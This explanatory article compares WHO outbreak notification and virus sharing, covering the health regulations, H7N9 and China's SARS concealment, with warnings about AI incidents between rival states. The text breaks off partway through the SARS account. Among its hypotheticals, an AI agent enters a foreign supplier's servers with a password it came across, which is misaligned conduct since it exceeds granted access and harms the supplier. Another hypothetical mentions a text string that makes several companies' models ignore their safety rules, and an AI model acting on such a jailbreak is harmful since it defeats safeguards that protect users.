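# What outbreak reporting through the World Health Organization teaches about AI warnings between rival states

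## What are outbreak notification, virus sharing and AI warnings?

Outbreak notification is a government's formal report to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, that a disease event on its territory may threaten other countries. Virus sharing means sending the virus behind such an event to laboratories abroad, as a physical sample or as its genetic sequence. WHO has coordinated an international network of influenza laboratories since 1952. For decades, countries that distrust each other have sent warnings and viruses through such arrangements, sometimes within days, but at other times they have sent them late or not at all.

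An AI warning is a message to another country or company about an incident involving an AI system, a dangerous capability, or a flaw that could affect the receiver. As with outbreak reports, the sender has to tell a rival something urgent that may be embarrassing or damaging to admit.

### What WHO is and what it can do

WHO was founded in 1948 and has its headquarters in Geneva, with six regional offices and a network of country offices. Delegates from its member states meet every year as the World Health Assembly, which approves the budget and chooses the Director-General, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a guide from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation.

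Sources differ on whether WHO has 193 or 194 members. KFF counts 193, because the United States announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete. The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026) reported that WHO still gave the number as 194 in a statement two days later. WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving. Only the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined, on condition that it paid what it owed, according to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*. WHO treats the exit as incomplete because the United States has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt of $278 million according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*.

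Argentina, which did not reserve a right to withdraw, has also given notice. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Assembly took note of this and resolved that no further action was desirable for now. WHO has left countries' status unclear before. When seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, it classed them as inactive, and they returned years later without formal readmission. For warnings between rivals, though, the practical position matters more than the legal one. The US government says that the international health rules no longer bind it, and it has been exploring agreements with individual countries to get outbreak information.

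Those rules are the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that obliges governments to notify WHO of certain events. The current version dates from 2005, with amendments from 2024. The treaty is binding but has no enforcement mechanism, as Just Security's *WHO's Pandemic Response and the International Health Regulations* points out, and WHO has been unable to discipline states that fail to meet their obligations. WHO also cannot dictate countries' domestic policies. It stressed in its January 2026 statement that during COVID-19 it had recommended masks, vaccines and distancing but had not imposed any of them. Many governments went beyond its advice and introduced strict travel bans, which Just Security considers probably justified in retrospect. The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, gives WHO no authority over national laws either.

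WHO also depends on its members for money. In 2024–2025, voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for particular activities, made up 83% of its revenue. After losing US funding, it cut almost 3,000 positions, 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. This dependence gives WHO some reason to be polite to governments it may need to challenge for not reporting outbreaks, but it does not show that WHO has held back in any particular case.

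WHO's remaining tool is information. WHO's *Alert and response* describes how its staff look for signs of outbreaks, assess the risk and pass on what they learn, partly through a secure Event Information Site for governments that are party to the regulations and partly through public notices. The Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern, the formal global alert under the regulations.

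An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still had that status in November 2026, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. By 11 November, WHO had counted 11,197 confirmed cases and 5,471 confirmed deaths there, and had listed confirmed cases in Uganda, France, Kenya and Nigeria. Half a year into the emergency, cases had more than doubled in three months. An alert of this kind helps other governments look out for imported cases, but this one has not contained the disease at its source, which is a separate task.

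### Warning, sample and sequence

Three things can cross a border in an outbreak: a warning, a physical sample of the virus, and genetic sequence data, which is the virus's genetic code in a form anyone can send electronically. Receivers can use these in different ways, as an influenza outbreak in China in 2013 shows.

On 29 March 2013 the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention finished confirming that three people had caught H7N9, a bird influenza virus never before reported in humans. All three died. China notified WHO on 31 March, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The notification by itself gave American doctors a reason to look for the virus. On 5 April the CDC asked state and local health departments to look for it in patients with symptoms who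 had come back from China in the previous ten days. By 29 April, 18 states had reported 37 such travellers, and none of them had H7N9.

On the day it notified WHO, China also published the sequences of the viruses from the three patients on GISAID, an online database of influenza genes (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017, *Data, disease and diplomacy*). A sequence lets a laboratory rebuild the parts of a virus it needs without handling the original. According to Rappuoli (2026), in *Craig Venter, a microbiologist*, the geneticist Craig Venter synthesised the genes for the virus's two main surface proteins the next day, Easter Monday, and an express delivery brought them to the vaccine company Novartis in Massachusetts on Tuesday morning. Within a week Rappuoli's team had both a conventional vaccine and an mRNA vaccine, by his account months before manufacturers could get the real virus.

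Rappuoli took part in this work and tells the story in a tribute to a colleague, so his account may be biased. "Ready" here means that the vaccines had been made. One of the two papers he cites reports immune responses in mice, and nobody had yet shown that the vaccines protected people. Not every laboratory waited months for the virus, since the CDC had two live H7N9 viruses from China by the time its report came out on 10 May. Still, vaccine developers started work from a published sequence alone, when shipping a virus and adapting it to grow in eggs would have taken far longer.

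Genome sequences alone left gaps in the assessment of H7N9. In mid-April, specialists scored the virus's pandemic risk with a tool that weighs ten elements. Six complete genomes were already public, but the specialists did not know whether the virus passed between laboratory animals, which was critical to judging whether it would spread between people. They scored the risk of sustained human spread at nearly 5 on a scale of 1 to 10, and *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* attributes this middling score partly to the missing information.

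Laboratories needed the live virus to fill such gaps. Once the CDC had its two samples from a Chinese laboratory in WHO's influenza network, it infected ferrets and mice and found that the virus multiplied readily in their airways. Laboratories also needed live virus to test for drug resistance, which a sequence can only suggest. The published sequence of a virus from one Shanghai patient contained a known marker of resistance to oseltamivir and zanamivir, the usual influenza drugs. Tests on a live virus from Anhui province showed that both drugs worked against that virus.

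Warning others and sharing viruses also carry different risks for the sender. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, who interviewed more than 20 people involved in influenza research and policy, found several reasons for holding back. Governments fear the economic damage of becoming known as the source of an outbreak. Scientists fear that others will publish first from their data. Poorer countries worry that foreign companies will turn their viruses into vaccines that they cannot afford. They discuss these as obstacles to sharing virus data, but the fear of economic damage applies even to a warning alone. The worries about credit and vaccines begin only when a country hands over material that others can work with.

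The sender can also benefit. In April 2013, international influenza experts joined a mission to Beijing and Shanghai, and two senior staff from China's influenza centre trained at the CDC for three months, according to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*.

A country can readily share information about an outbreak but be slow to share virus samples, because the two have different drawbacks. Fortune's *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year* (2018) relayed a *New York Times* report that China had kept H7N9 samples from American researchers for over a year, possibly because of the US-China trade war. The CDC disputed part of this, saying that it had received a majority of the samples it had asked for and that Chinese researchers had consistently shared clinical and epidemiological data. Even by the CDC's milder account, China kept sharing data but did not send all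 the samples the CDC requested, so whether it "shared" H7N9 depends on what kind of sharing is meant.

### What an AI warning would contain

Like the notification of 31 March, an AI warning is a message, and its value depends on what the receiver can do after reading it. Its contents would vary with the kind of danger, as three hypothetical cases show.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could cause harm. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to maintain its software, and the agent enters a foreign supplier's servers with a password it came across. The supplier and its government would want to know when this happened, which accounts the agent used, what it changed and whether it is still running. Most of this information quickly becomes less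 useful. A full account a month later would help investigators but do little for anyone trying to shut the agent out.

An AI warning can concern a dangerous capability that has not yet caused an incident. For example, a developer testing an unreleased model might discover that it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in power station control systems without expert help. The warning would describe what the model did in the tests, who has access to it and how soon other developers' models are likely to do the same. Other governments could use that time to secure their power stations, but they might also read the warning as a boast or a threat, which seldom happens with influenza reports.

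The third case is a flaw that several systems share. For example, a researcher might find that one short string of text makes the models of four companies, two of them in a rival country, ignore their safety rules. The warning has to reach all four companies with enough detail for their engineers to reproduce the failure. This warning closely resembles a virus sequence, because the receiver can start work on a remedy at once. But anyone who intercepts it can also abuse the models until the companies have repaired them. The nearest equivalent of a live virus sample would be the model itself, which few companies would give to a competitor.

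In all three cases, a company may well be the first to know. China's public health system detected H7N9 and a state laboratory confirmed it, so the government that had to report to WHO already had the facts. An AI developer runs its own tests and keeps its own records, so its government may know nothing until the developer shares the information, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. The warning might then go from the company to its own government and on to a foreign one, or directly to a competing company. The health rules offer no model for the company's role, because the parties to them are states and the duty to notify falls on governments.

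A company also has its own reasons to stay silent, since a warning could lead to lawsuits, drive away customers or give a rival useful details. Its government may also forbid it to tell a foreign competitor about a weakness that the country's own intelligence services would like to use. A foreign government that receives a warning has to decide whether the company is speaking for itself or for its government.

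An international body might help with some of this by offering a known contact point at all hours, agreed rules on what to report, and a relay between parties that do not talk to each other. But it could equally add a slow and underfunded intermediary to a message that one phone call would have delivered. Under what conditions, if any, does an international body help rivals warn each other quickly?

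In three episodes in WHO's history, warnings or viruses were not shared as they should have been, or governments still dispute whether they were. In 2002 and 2003 China concealed the early spread of SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, and WHO's members afterwards rewrote the health regulations. On 20 December 2006 Indonesia, which then had more human cases of the bird influenza H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending its virus samples abroad in a dispute over who benefited from them. At the start of COVID-19, WHO says it asked China about pneumonia cases in the city of Wuhan and alerted other countries within days. The US government maintains that WHO's leaders praised China despite evidence that it was underreporting cases and suppressing information, according to WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO*.

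## What must a country tell WHO, and what happens if it stays silent?

A government that is party to the IHR must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event on its territory may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It must also answer WHO's questions about suspected outbreaks within 24 hours. If it stays silent, WHO can collect information from other sources and, in some circumstances, pass it to other governments without the country's consent. WHO cannot send in inspectors uninvited or punish anyone.

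Governments were arguing about duties to report outbreaks long before WHO existed. *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State* (Villarreal, 2022) traces the idea to an 1874 conference in Vienna, where delegates approved a permanent commission to pass on news of cholera. Their governments never set it up. At an 1881 conference, Italy's delegate argued that legal rules would make clear what each country had to report and would bind all sides equally. European states agreed the first binding duty to notify in Dresden in 1893, and the delegates already worried that reports could harm trade.

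WHO's first rules, from 1951, required governments to report epidemics of six listed diseases within 24 hours. By 1981, according to Phelan and Gostin's *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (2025), only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left on the list, so governments did not have to report a new disease. WHO's members asked for a revision in 1995 but adopted one only in 2005, after SARS had exposed the gap.

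The 2005 version of the International Health Regulations covers events of any kind, and a UK Government protocol lists chemical and radiological events among them. By December 2025, 197 states were party to it. The World Health Assembly can adopt such regulations for all WHO members, and they bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline. The older conventions bound a state only after it ratified them.

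### From the hospital ward to WHO

Before a government can report an event, someone in the country must notice it. Annex 1 of the IHR lists what each country must be able to do. Local health workers should spot illness or death above the level expected for the time and place, and report it upward immediately. Where a country has regional health officials, they check the report and pass anything urgent to the capital. National officials must be able to assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours.

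Once a government concludes that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), it has 24 hours to notify WHO under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations (IHR). It must also report any health measures it has taken in response. The notification goes through the country's National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour. WHO has its own contact points, open around the clock, for messages to governments.

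The IHR set no overall limit on the time between the first report reaching the capital and the country notifying WHO. The two periods add up to 72 hours, but the 48 hours are a standard for what a country must be able to do, and Article 6 doesn't limit how long a particular assessment may last. The 24 hours therefore start when the government has finished its assessment. Local officials have no fixed deadline either, so a mayor who keeps an outbreak quiet delays every later step.

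China's report of H7N9 in 2013 shows how hard it is to check from outside whether a country met the deadline. China notified WHO two days after confirming the first cases, but the 24-hour limit starts when the government finishes its assessment, and outsiders can't tell from those dates alone when that was.

Several governments tried to close this gap. In proposed amendments that WHO (2023) published, Russia and Malaysia suggested a 48-hour limit on the assessment, starting when the Focal Point receives information about the event. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed much the same. The limit was not added to Article 6, even though both Russia and the United States had proposed one.

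After the first message, the government must keep WHO informed. Under Article 6, it should send details where possible, such as laboratory results, the source of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions affecting spread. It should also report difficulties and any help it needs. The information must be timely and sufficiently detailed, but this stage has no deadline in hours.

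The list doesn't include virus samples, so a country can meet its duty to warn without sharing them. A separate article requires governments to make it easier to transport specimens, subject to national law, but this is much weaker than a duty to send them. Phelan and Gostin count access to samples and genetic sequence data among the matters that the 2024 amendments left out entirely.

Under Article 7, a government that has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may constitute a PHEIC must give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin. The wording is broad enough to cover a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, which a government might be least willing to discuss.

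Article 8 lets a government consult WHO about events that fall below the threshold or are too poorly understood to judge. The government keeps WHO advised in confidence and discusses what to do. A marked-up text from the Council of the EU shows that the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", so governments are now encouraged to consult WHO about such events. "Should" is still weaker than the "shall" in Article 6, but it makes silence during the uncertain early days harder to defend.

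### The Annex 2 test

Officials decide whether to notify WHO of an event by using the flowchart in Annex 2, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. A government must always report a case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype, without working through the flowchart's questions. H7N9 was one such influenza subtype. The older flowchart included only polio caused by wild-type virus, whereas the UK's protocol, which reflects the 2024 amendments, includes polio caused by polioviruses in general.

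Any other event of potential international concern goes through four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. It does not have to know the cause, because the *Decision Instrument* expressly covers events of unknown cause or source. Notifying WHO is not the same as declaring an emergency, since the test is whether the event *may* be a PHEIC.

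Suppose a hospital in a provincial town admits eight adults with severe pneumonia in a week, instead of the usual one or two, and routine tests find no cause. The table shows how national officials might answer as evidence arrives.

| What officials know | Serious? | Unusual? | Spread abroad? | Restrictions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: eight patients, no deaths, no known cause | Arguable | Yes | No sign | No sign | One clear yes: consult WHO and reassess |
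| Day 3: two patients have died and a nurse is ill | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Two clear yeses: notify within 24 hours |
| Day 5: a traveller from the town falls ill abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Already notified: send the new details |
| Day 6: a laboratory finds a new influenza subtype | – | – | – | – | Notifiable on this ground alone |

The first row is the difficult one. Annex 2 gives examples to help with each question, and for seriousness, officials should ask whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time and population, and whether the event could have a high public health impact. An official who considers the potential impact of an unidentified disease could answer yes on day 1 and would then have to notify, while a colleague who considers the absence of deaths could honestly wait. The examples are not binding, so neither would clearly be breaking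 the rules.

New evidence can also reduce the number of yes answers. If a laboratory had traced the eight cases on day 2 to bacteria in a hotel's cooling tower, a familiar source of pneumonia that does not normally spread between people, the event would no longer be mysterious and would be unlikely to cross a border. The government might then answer yes to one question or none, and so have no duty to notify WHO.

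When an event does not meet the criteria for notification, the flowchart directs officials to reassess it as more information becomes available, but sets no deadline. A government that wants to delay can keep waiting for another test result, and outsiders would find it hard to prove bad faith. Still, the flowchart makes delay harder than the old list did, because a government can no longer argue that an unnamed disease is none of WHO's business.

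The fourth question in Annex 2 is odd because it is about how other governments will behave. Villarreal describes fear of other states' measures as perhaps the most visible and longstanding reason for not reporting outbreaks, yet under Annex 2 that fear counts towards notifying. An official who keeps quiet about a serious outbreak because it could lead to a travel ban has, in effect, answered yes to two of the questions, which is enough to require notification.

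### What WHO can do about a silent government

Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from sources other than the government concerned, which could include a newspaper article or a message from a doctor. It must assess the report and then ask the government about it before taking any action. It must also share the information with the states party to the IHR, and may keep the source confidential only where this is duly justified. A doctor who reports an outbreak against the wishes of an authoritarian government therefore depends on WHO to decide that confidentiality is justified.

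Other governments have reporting duties too. Under Article 9, a country that finds an imported or exported human case, contaminated goods or an infected carrier such as a mosquito must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. In the pneumonia example, the country where the traveller fell ill on day 5 would have to report the case, even if the traveller's own government had said nothing.

WHO's request for confirmation is called verification. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to provide whatever public health information is available. A government could answer that it is investigating and has nothing more to share yet. This might technically comply with the rule for a day or two, but it would leave a dated record of WHO's request.

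WHO then offers to help the government assess the outbreak, on site if necessary. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO should share the information it has with other governments. WHO must take the country's views into account but does not need its agreement.

For information that governments themselves supply, Article 11 contains a promise of confidentiality. Unless the government agrees, WHO does not make a notification or consultation generally available to other countries until at least one of these conditions applies:

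- the Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods that may be affected requires international control measures immediately.

WHO must consult the government before it releases anything under this article, but again the government has no veto. The last condition gives WHO the most discretion. If the eight patients lived next to a busy international airport, WHO could argue that the condition was met well before anyone fell ill abroad. WHO may go further and publish the information if other information about the same event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account.

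This confidentiality could leave a neighbouring country unaware of the outbreak on day 3 of the example, when WHO would already know. But it also gives the government a reason to report before it is certain. The promise covers notifications, consultations and reports about imported or exported cases, but not reports that WHO picks up from the press or from doctors. A government therefore has more control over who hears the news if it reports first than if it waits until someone else does. Between rivals this may matter more than the deadlines, because the government can tell WHO without having to tell its rival directly.

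### Declaring an emergency, and other countries' reactions

Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must consult the country concerned under Article 12. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts to advise on recommendations. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Committee advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The country can put its case to the Committee, which should include at least one expert it has nominated, but cannot postpone the meeting to do so.

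The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or isolating patients. They expire after three months unless he or she extends them. The IHR define both these and the longer-lasting "standing" recommendations as non-binding advice.

Countries hesitate to report outbreaks partly because of how others might react, so the IHR also limit those reactions. Article 43 allows a government to go beyond WHO's recommendations, but its measures must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people equally well. It must base them on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific advice from WHO.

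A government has stricter duties when its measure significantly interferes with travel or trade, which generally means refusing people or goods entry or departure, or delaying them for more than 24 hours. The government must inform WHO within 48 hours of introducing the measure and explain the health reasons, unless WHO had already recommended it. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the government to reconsider, and a country affected by the measure may ask for talks.

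None of this can force a government to lift a travel ban. In FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), Gian Luca Burci, a professor of international law in Geneva, cites the COVID-19 border closures as proof that governments keep the final say. The closures also show governments deciding whether to report an outbreak that Article 43 offers little protection against such bans. Phelan and Gostin regret that the 2024 amendments did not clarify the rules on travel restrictions, which they think could delay reporting.

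### No inspectors, penalties or compulsory court

WHO has no right to enter a country to investigate an outbreak. Its staff can take part in an on-site assessment only if the government accepts WHO's offer of help or requests it. As Villarreal puts it, there is no international "health police". WHO can compare a government's account with press reports, data from other countries and the health of travellers who leave, but it cannot demand hospital records or access to a laboratory.

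The treaty sets no penalty for a government that breaks the 24-hour rule. WHO could not force China to provide more accurate or timely information about COVID-19, as FactCheck.org notes, and the amended rules do not change that.

Article 56, on disputes, has the same weakness. Two states that disagree about how to interpret or apply the IHR must first try to settle the matter by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. They may then agree to refer it to the Director-General. Binding arbitration is possible only if both states have declared that they accept it as compulsory, and a government that expects complaints about its reporting can decline to make that declaration. Even two willing states would be unlikely to finish an arbitration while the outbreak was still new, so the procedure could at most settle blame afterwards. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Health Assembly,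 which is made up of member governments.

A silent government mainly risks exposure. Ayelet Berman, a global health lawyer at the National University of Singapore, told FactCheck.org that countries that ignore WHO's recommendations may face international scrutiny and political backlash, even though they are not legally required to follow them. A government that fails to report an outbreak could face the same pressure, but only once someone outside the government knows about it. The rules on unofficial sources and on reports from other countries therefore serve much of the purpose that inspections might serve under another treaty. They work best when an outbreak has crossed a border or local doctors can speak freely, and worst when a government controls its press and the outbreak has not yet spread, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

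### The 2024 amendments

COVID-19 led governments to reopen the text. According to Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, the United States started the process in January 2022 by proposing 13 amendments, which it said would make the steps for detecting and reporting outbreaks clearer and more transparent. Other governments added their own, and negotiators eventually had more than 300 proposals to consider. The Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024. WHO (2024) formally notified governments on 19 September 2024, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for states that had not opted out.

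The most prominent addition is the "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert. It is a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The first three are that the event is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of health systems there, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth is that it requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies through the same procedure as for a PHEIC, and the resulting recommendations are also non-binding.

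The amendments also require each country to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules at home. Previously, countries needed only a Focal Point to handle messages. China has given both jobs to its National Disease Control and Prevention Administration. Other new provisions address poorer countries' access to vaccines and medicines, and set up a mechanism to help them find money for surveillance and outbreak response.

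A new committee of all the states party to the IHR will help carry out the rules. It must meet at least every two years, and its first meeting was due by September 2026. Phelan and Gostin, quoted by FactCheck.org, call it the first mechanism in the IHR for government compliance with legal norms. But the committee can only facilitate and consult, and it must work in a non-punitive way. The United States and the European Union had wanted a sharper focus on compliance, while the adopted model came from WHO's African members. A country that hid an outbreak might face awkward questions at a meeting a year or more later.

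Besides the 48-hour limit, negotiators dropped a proposed "early action alert" for events that do not amount to a PHEIC but need recommendations from WHO. The alert would have given WHO an option between saying nothing publicly and declaring an emergency. At least one government seems not to have noticed the change. In a July 2025 letter, Algeria welcomed the creation of an early warning mechanism before the declaration of a PHEIC, which the adopted text does not contain.

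Governments still disagree about how far the original proposals threatened national sovereignty. Ashley Dalton, then a British health minister, told members in UK Parliament's *International Health Regulations amendments* (2025) that nobody had ever proposed giving WHO power to impose lockdowns, vaccination or border restrictions on the UK. Slovakia had complained to WHO in November 2023 that a number of the proposals, as first submitted, would conflict with its constitutional order and legal guarantees of its sovereignty. Slovakia's letter did not name the proposals, so the two governments may have been describing different ones. Both were describing drafts, and WHO's recommendations remain advice in the adopted text.

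Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, did so because they had not yet completed the approval that their own law requires. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States did not give that reason. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change to the timetable, which moved their starting date to September 2026. The Netherlands also rejected the 2024 package. Different versions of the IHR therefore apply to different countries. These differences matter less for reporting, because the core duties to notify within 24 hours and to answer WHO's requests were already in the 2005 text.

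### Why the United States rejected them

The US rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. In a joint statement published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments significantly expanded WHO's authority and would give it undue influence over American health policy. They also said that the terms were vague, that there had been too little public consultation, and that the changes endangered free speech and forced countries to adopt digital health documents. They added that the amendments did too little about WHO's susceptibility to political influence and censorship during outbreaks, most notably from China. In a video, Kennedy also claimed that WHO could order lockdowns. He conceded that many of the amendments were non-binding but said that many countries would find them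 hard to resist in practice.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied within days. He regretted the decision and pointed out that the United States had helped to negotiate the amendments, according to *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'* (Cullinan, 2025). He said the changes were meant to improve cooperation between countries, not to empower WHO, which had never been able to mandate lockdowns or travel restrictions. He also rejected the charge that WHO was politically biased.

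The text supports Tedros on WHO's powers and on health documents. It defines recommendations as non-binding, and Article 35 allows health documents in digital or non-digital form. Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University told FactCheck.org that the claim about sovereignty was "entirely untrue". He helped draft the amendments, so he is not neutral, but Berman and Burci reached the same conclusion about WHO's powers.

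The complaint about speech has more merit. Annex 1 now lists addressing misinformation and disinformation among the capacities that countries must develop, though it does not require censorship. Switzerland accepted the amendments but entered a reservation on this point, citing freedom of expression. The US could have made a similar reservation.

The complaint about China is partly right as well. The amendments don't let WHO compel a secretive government to share information, and the new committee cannot punish one. But fixing this would require a WHO with stronger powers, which the same US statement opposed. Gostin accused Kennedy of condemning WHO both for having enforcement powers and for lacking them. American negotiators had faced a similar conflict when they asked for faster reporting and firmer compliance but also insisted, as Cullinan reports, that they would not accept an agreement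 that undermined US sovereignty. Any inspection right strong enough to get WHO into Wuhan's hospitals would have applied to American hospitals too.

Rejecting the amendments did not by itself release the United States from the 2005 IHR. Kennedy and Rubio noted in their statement that the amendments would have become binding regardless of the country's withdrawal from WHO, which implies that the IHR and WHO membership are separate commitments. The government later made a much larger claim, that the IHR as a whole no longer bind it. Article 64 lets states that are party to the IHR but not members of WHO withdraw on six months' notice. The wording leaves unclear whether this covers a country that joined the IHR as a WHO member and then left WHO.

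## What happened when China concealed SARS in 2003?

SARS appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China's government first reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003 and left most of Beijing's cases out of its official count until 20 April. According to *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, SARS had infected 8,098 people in 26 countries and killed 774 by the time WHO announced on 5 July that governments had contained the outbreak.

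China did not break the IHR by staying silent about SARS, because the rules required states to report only three diseases and SARS was new. WHO could investigate an outbreak only if the government agreed. It therefore had to find out about SARS and warn others without any right to the information it needed.

### Rumours from Guangdong

The first known case dates from 16 November, in the city of Foshan. A week later, a participant from Guangdong at a workshop in Beijing told a WHO influenza expert about a serious outbreak that was killing many patients and affecting hospital staff.

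On 27 November the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a computer system that Canada's health ministry had developed, picked up media reports of an influenza outbreak in China. GPHIN searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease and collected over 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 deserved further analysis. It gave WHO its first hint of about 40% of the outbreaks WHO verified each year, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003).

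GPHIN found Chinese reports of the outbreak almost two months before it published its first English report on 21 January. It could present information only in English and French, and analysts translated just the titles of some Chinese articles, according to Peterson's draft teaching case *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2008), which draws on GAO's report.

On 5 and 11 December, WHO asked China about the reports. China replied on 12 December that laboratories had examined 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them type B, and that case numbers were normal for the season. Heymann and Rodier, who both worked at WHO, write in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004) that the reply reassured the organization. Later investigations suggested that influenza and SARS had both been spreading in Guangdong. The reply may therefore have been accurate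 about influenza, which the media reports had described, even though it contained no information about the new disease.

On 23 January, officials in Guangdong completed a report on how the disease spread, its symptoms and how to prevent it, and sent it to the province's hospitals. WHO, Hong Kong and Taiwan did not receive it. Provincial officials told GAO that only the Ministry of Health could share such information abroad, and China's secrecy regulations treated information on widespread epidemics as highly classified. Peterson reports that even the ministry could not read the document for three days, because it reached Beijing marked "Top Secret" and nobody with the right clearance was there.

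The public found out anyway. On 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began receiving a text message about a "fatal flu" in the city, and phone users forwarded it more than 125 million times in three days. On 10 February WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The same day, a report appeared on ProMED-mail, an outbreak email list with 40,000 subscribers in 165 countries.

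On 11 February, the Ministry of Health told WHO that Guangdong had had 305 cases and five deaths. It added the next day that the outbreak had begun on 16 November and was coming under control. The timing suggests that the rumours pushed the ministry into reporting, although it had already sent a second team of experts to Guangzhou on 9 February. *Epidemiologic clues to SARS origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) found that cases in Guangdong had peaked in the first week of February, so the report came too late to help with the worst of the outbreak there.

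### Spread abroad and WHO's alerts

On 21 February Liu Jianlun, a doctor from Guangdong who had treated SARS patients, spent a night at a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least 16 other guests on his floor, according to Fleck's *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. Those guests started outbreaks in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

WHO experts arrived in Beijing on 23 February, but the authorities did not let them go to Guangdong until 2 April. Scientists were also unsure what was causing the outbreak. China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention had wrongly blamed the bacterium *Chlamydia*. WHO feared a new influenza strain because Hong Kong had just found the bird influenza H5N1 in a father and son who had visited the mainland. GAO attributes WHO's delay in issuing an alert both to this uncertainty and to China's lack of cooperation.

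The response in Vietnam was faster. On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist in Hanoi, told WHO's regional office about an unusual pneumonia at a private hospital. A WHO team was there by 8 March. Urbani caught SARS and died on 29 March. On 28 April Vietnam became the first country to contain its outbreak. GAO says Vietnam's early cooperation may have made its outbreak less severe.

On 12 March, as hospital staff fell ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong, WHO issued a global alert. A stronger alert on 15 March named the disease, described the symptoms and advised travellers to watch for them. At 2 a.m. Geneva time that day, Singapore's government had told WHO that a doctor who had treated SARS patients was flying home from New York with symptoms. WHO identified the flight, and the doctor and two relatives went into isolation at its stopover in Frankfurt. They did not infect anyone else in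 Germany. Singapore's warning worked because it was about a particular person, and Germany could act within hours.

The places that already had cases before WHO's alert of 12 March had the worst outbreaks, according to its *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). All the places that imported cases later, except Taiwan, prevented further spread or kept it to a few cases. WHO was judging its own work, and some countries had other advantages, such as the planning the United States did after the anthrax letters of 2001. But many hospital staff in newly affected countries said the alert had helped them detect and isolate patients quickly. Before it, doctors and nurses had been treating SARS patients without protecting themselves.

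### Beijing's missing cases

On 26 March China raised its figures for Guangdong to 792 cases and 31 deaths up to the end of February, partly because the new figures covered a longer period. On 2 April WHO advised people to postpone all but essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and the Chinese authorities let its team go to the province the same day. China's government disputed the travel advice and denied that it had been slow to release information.

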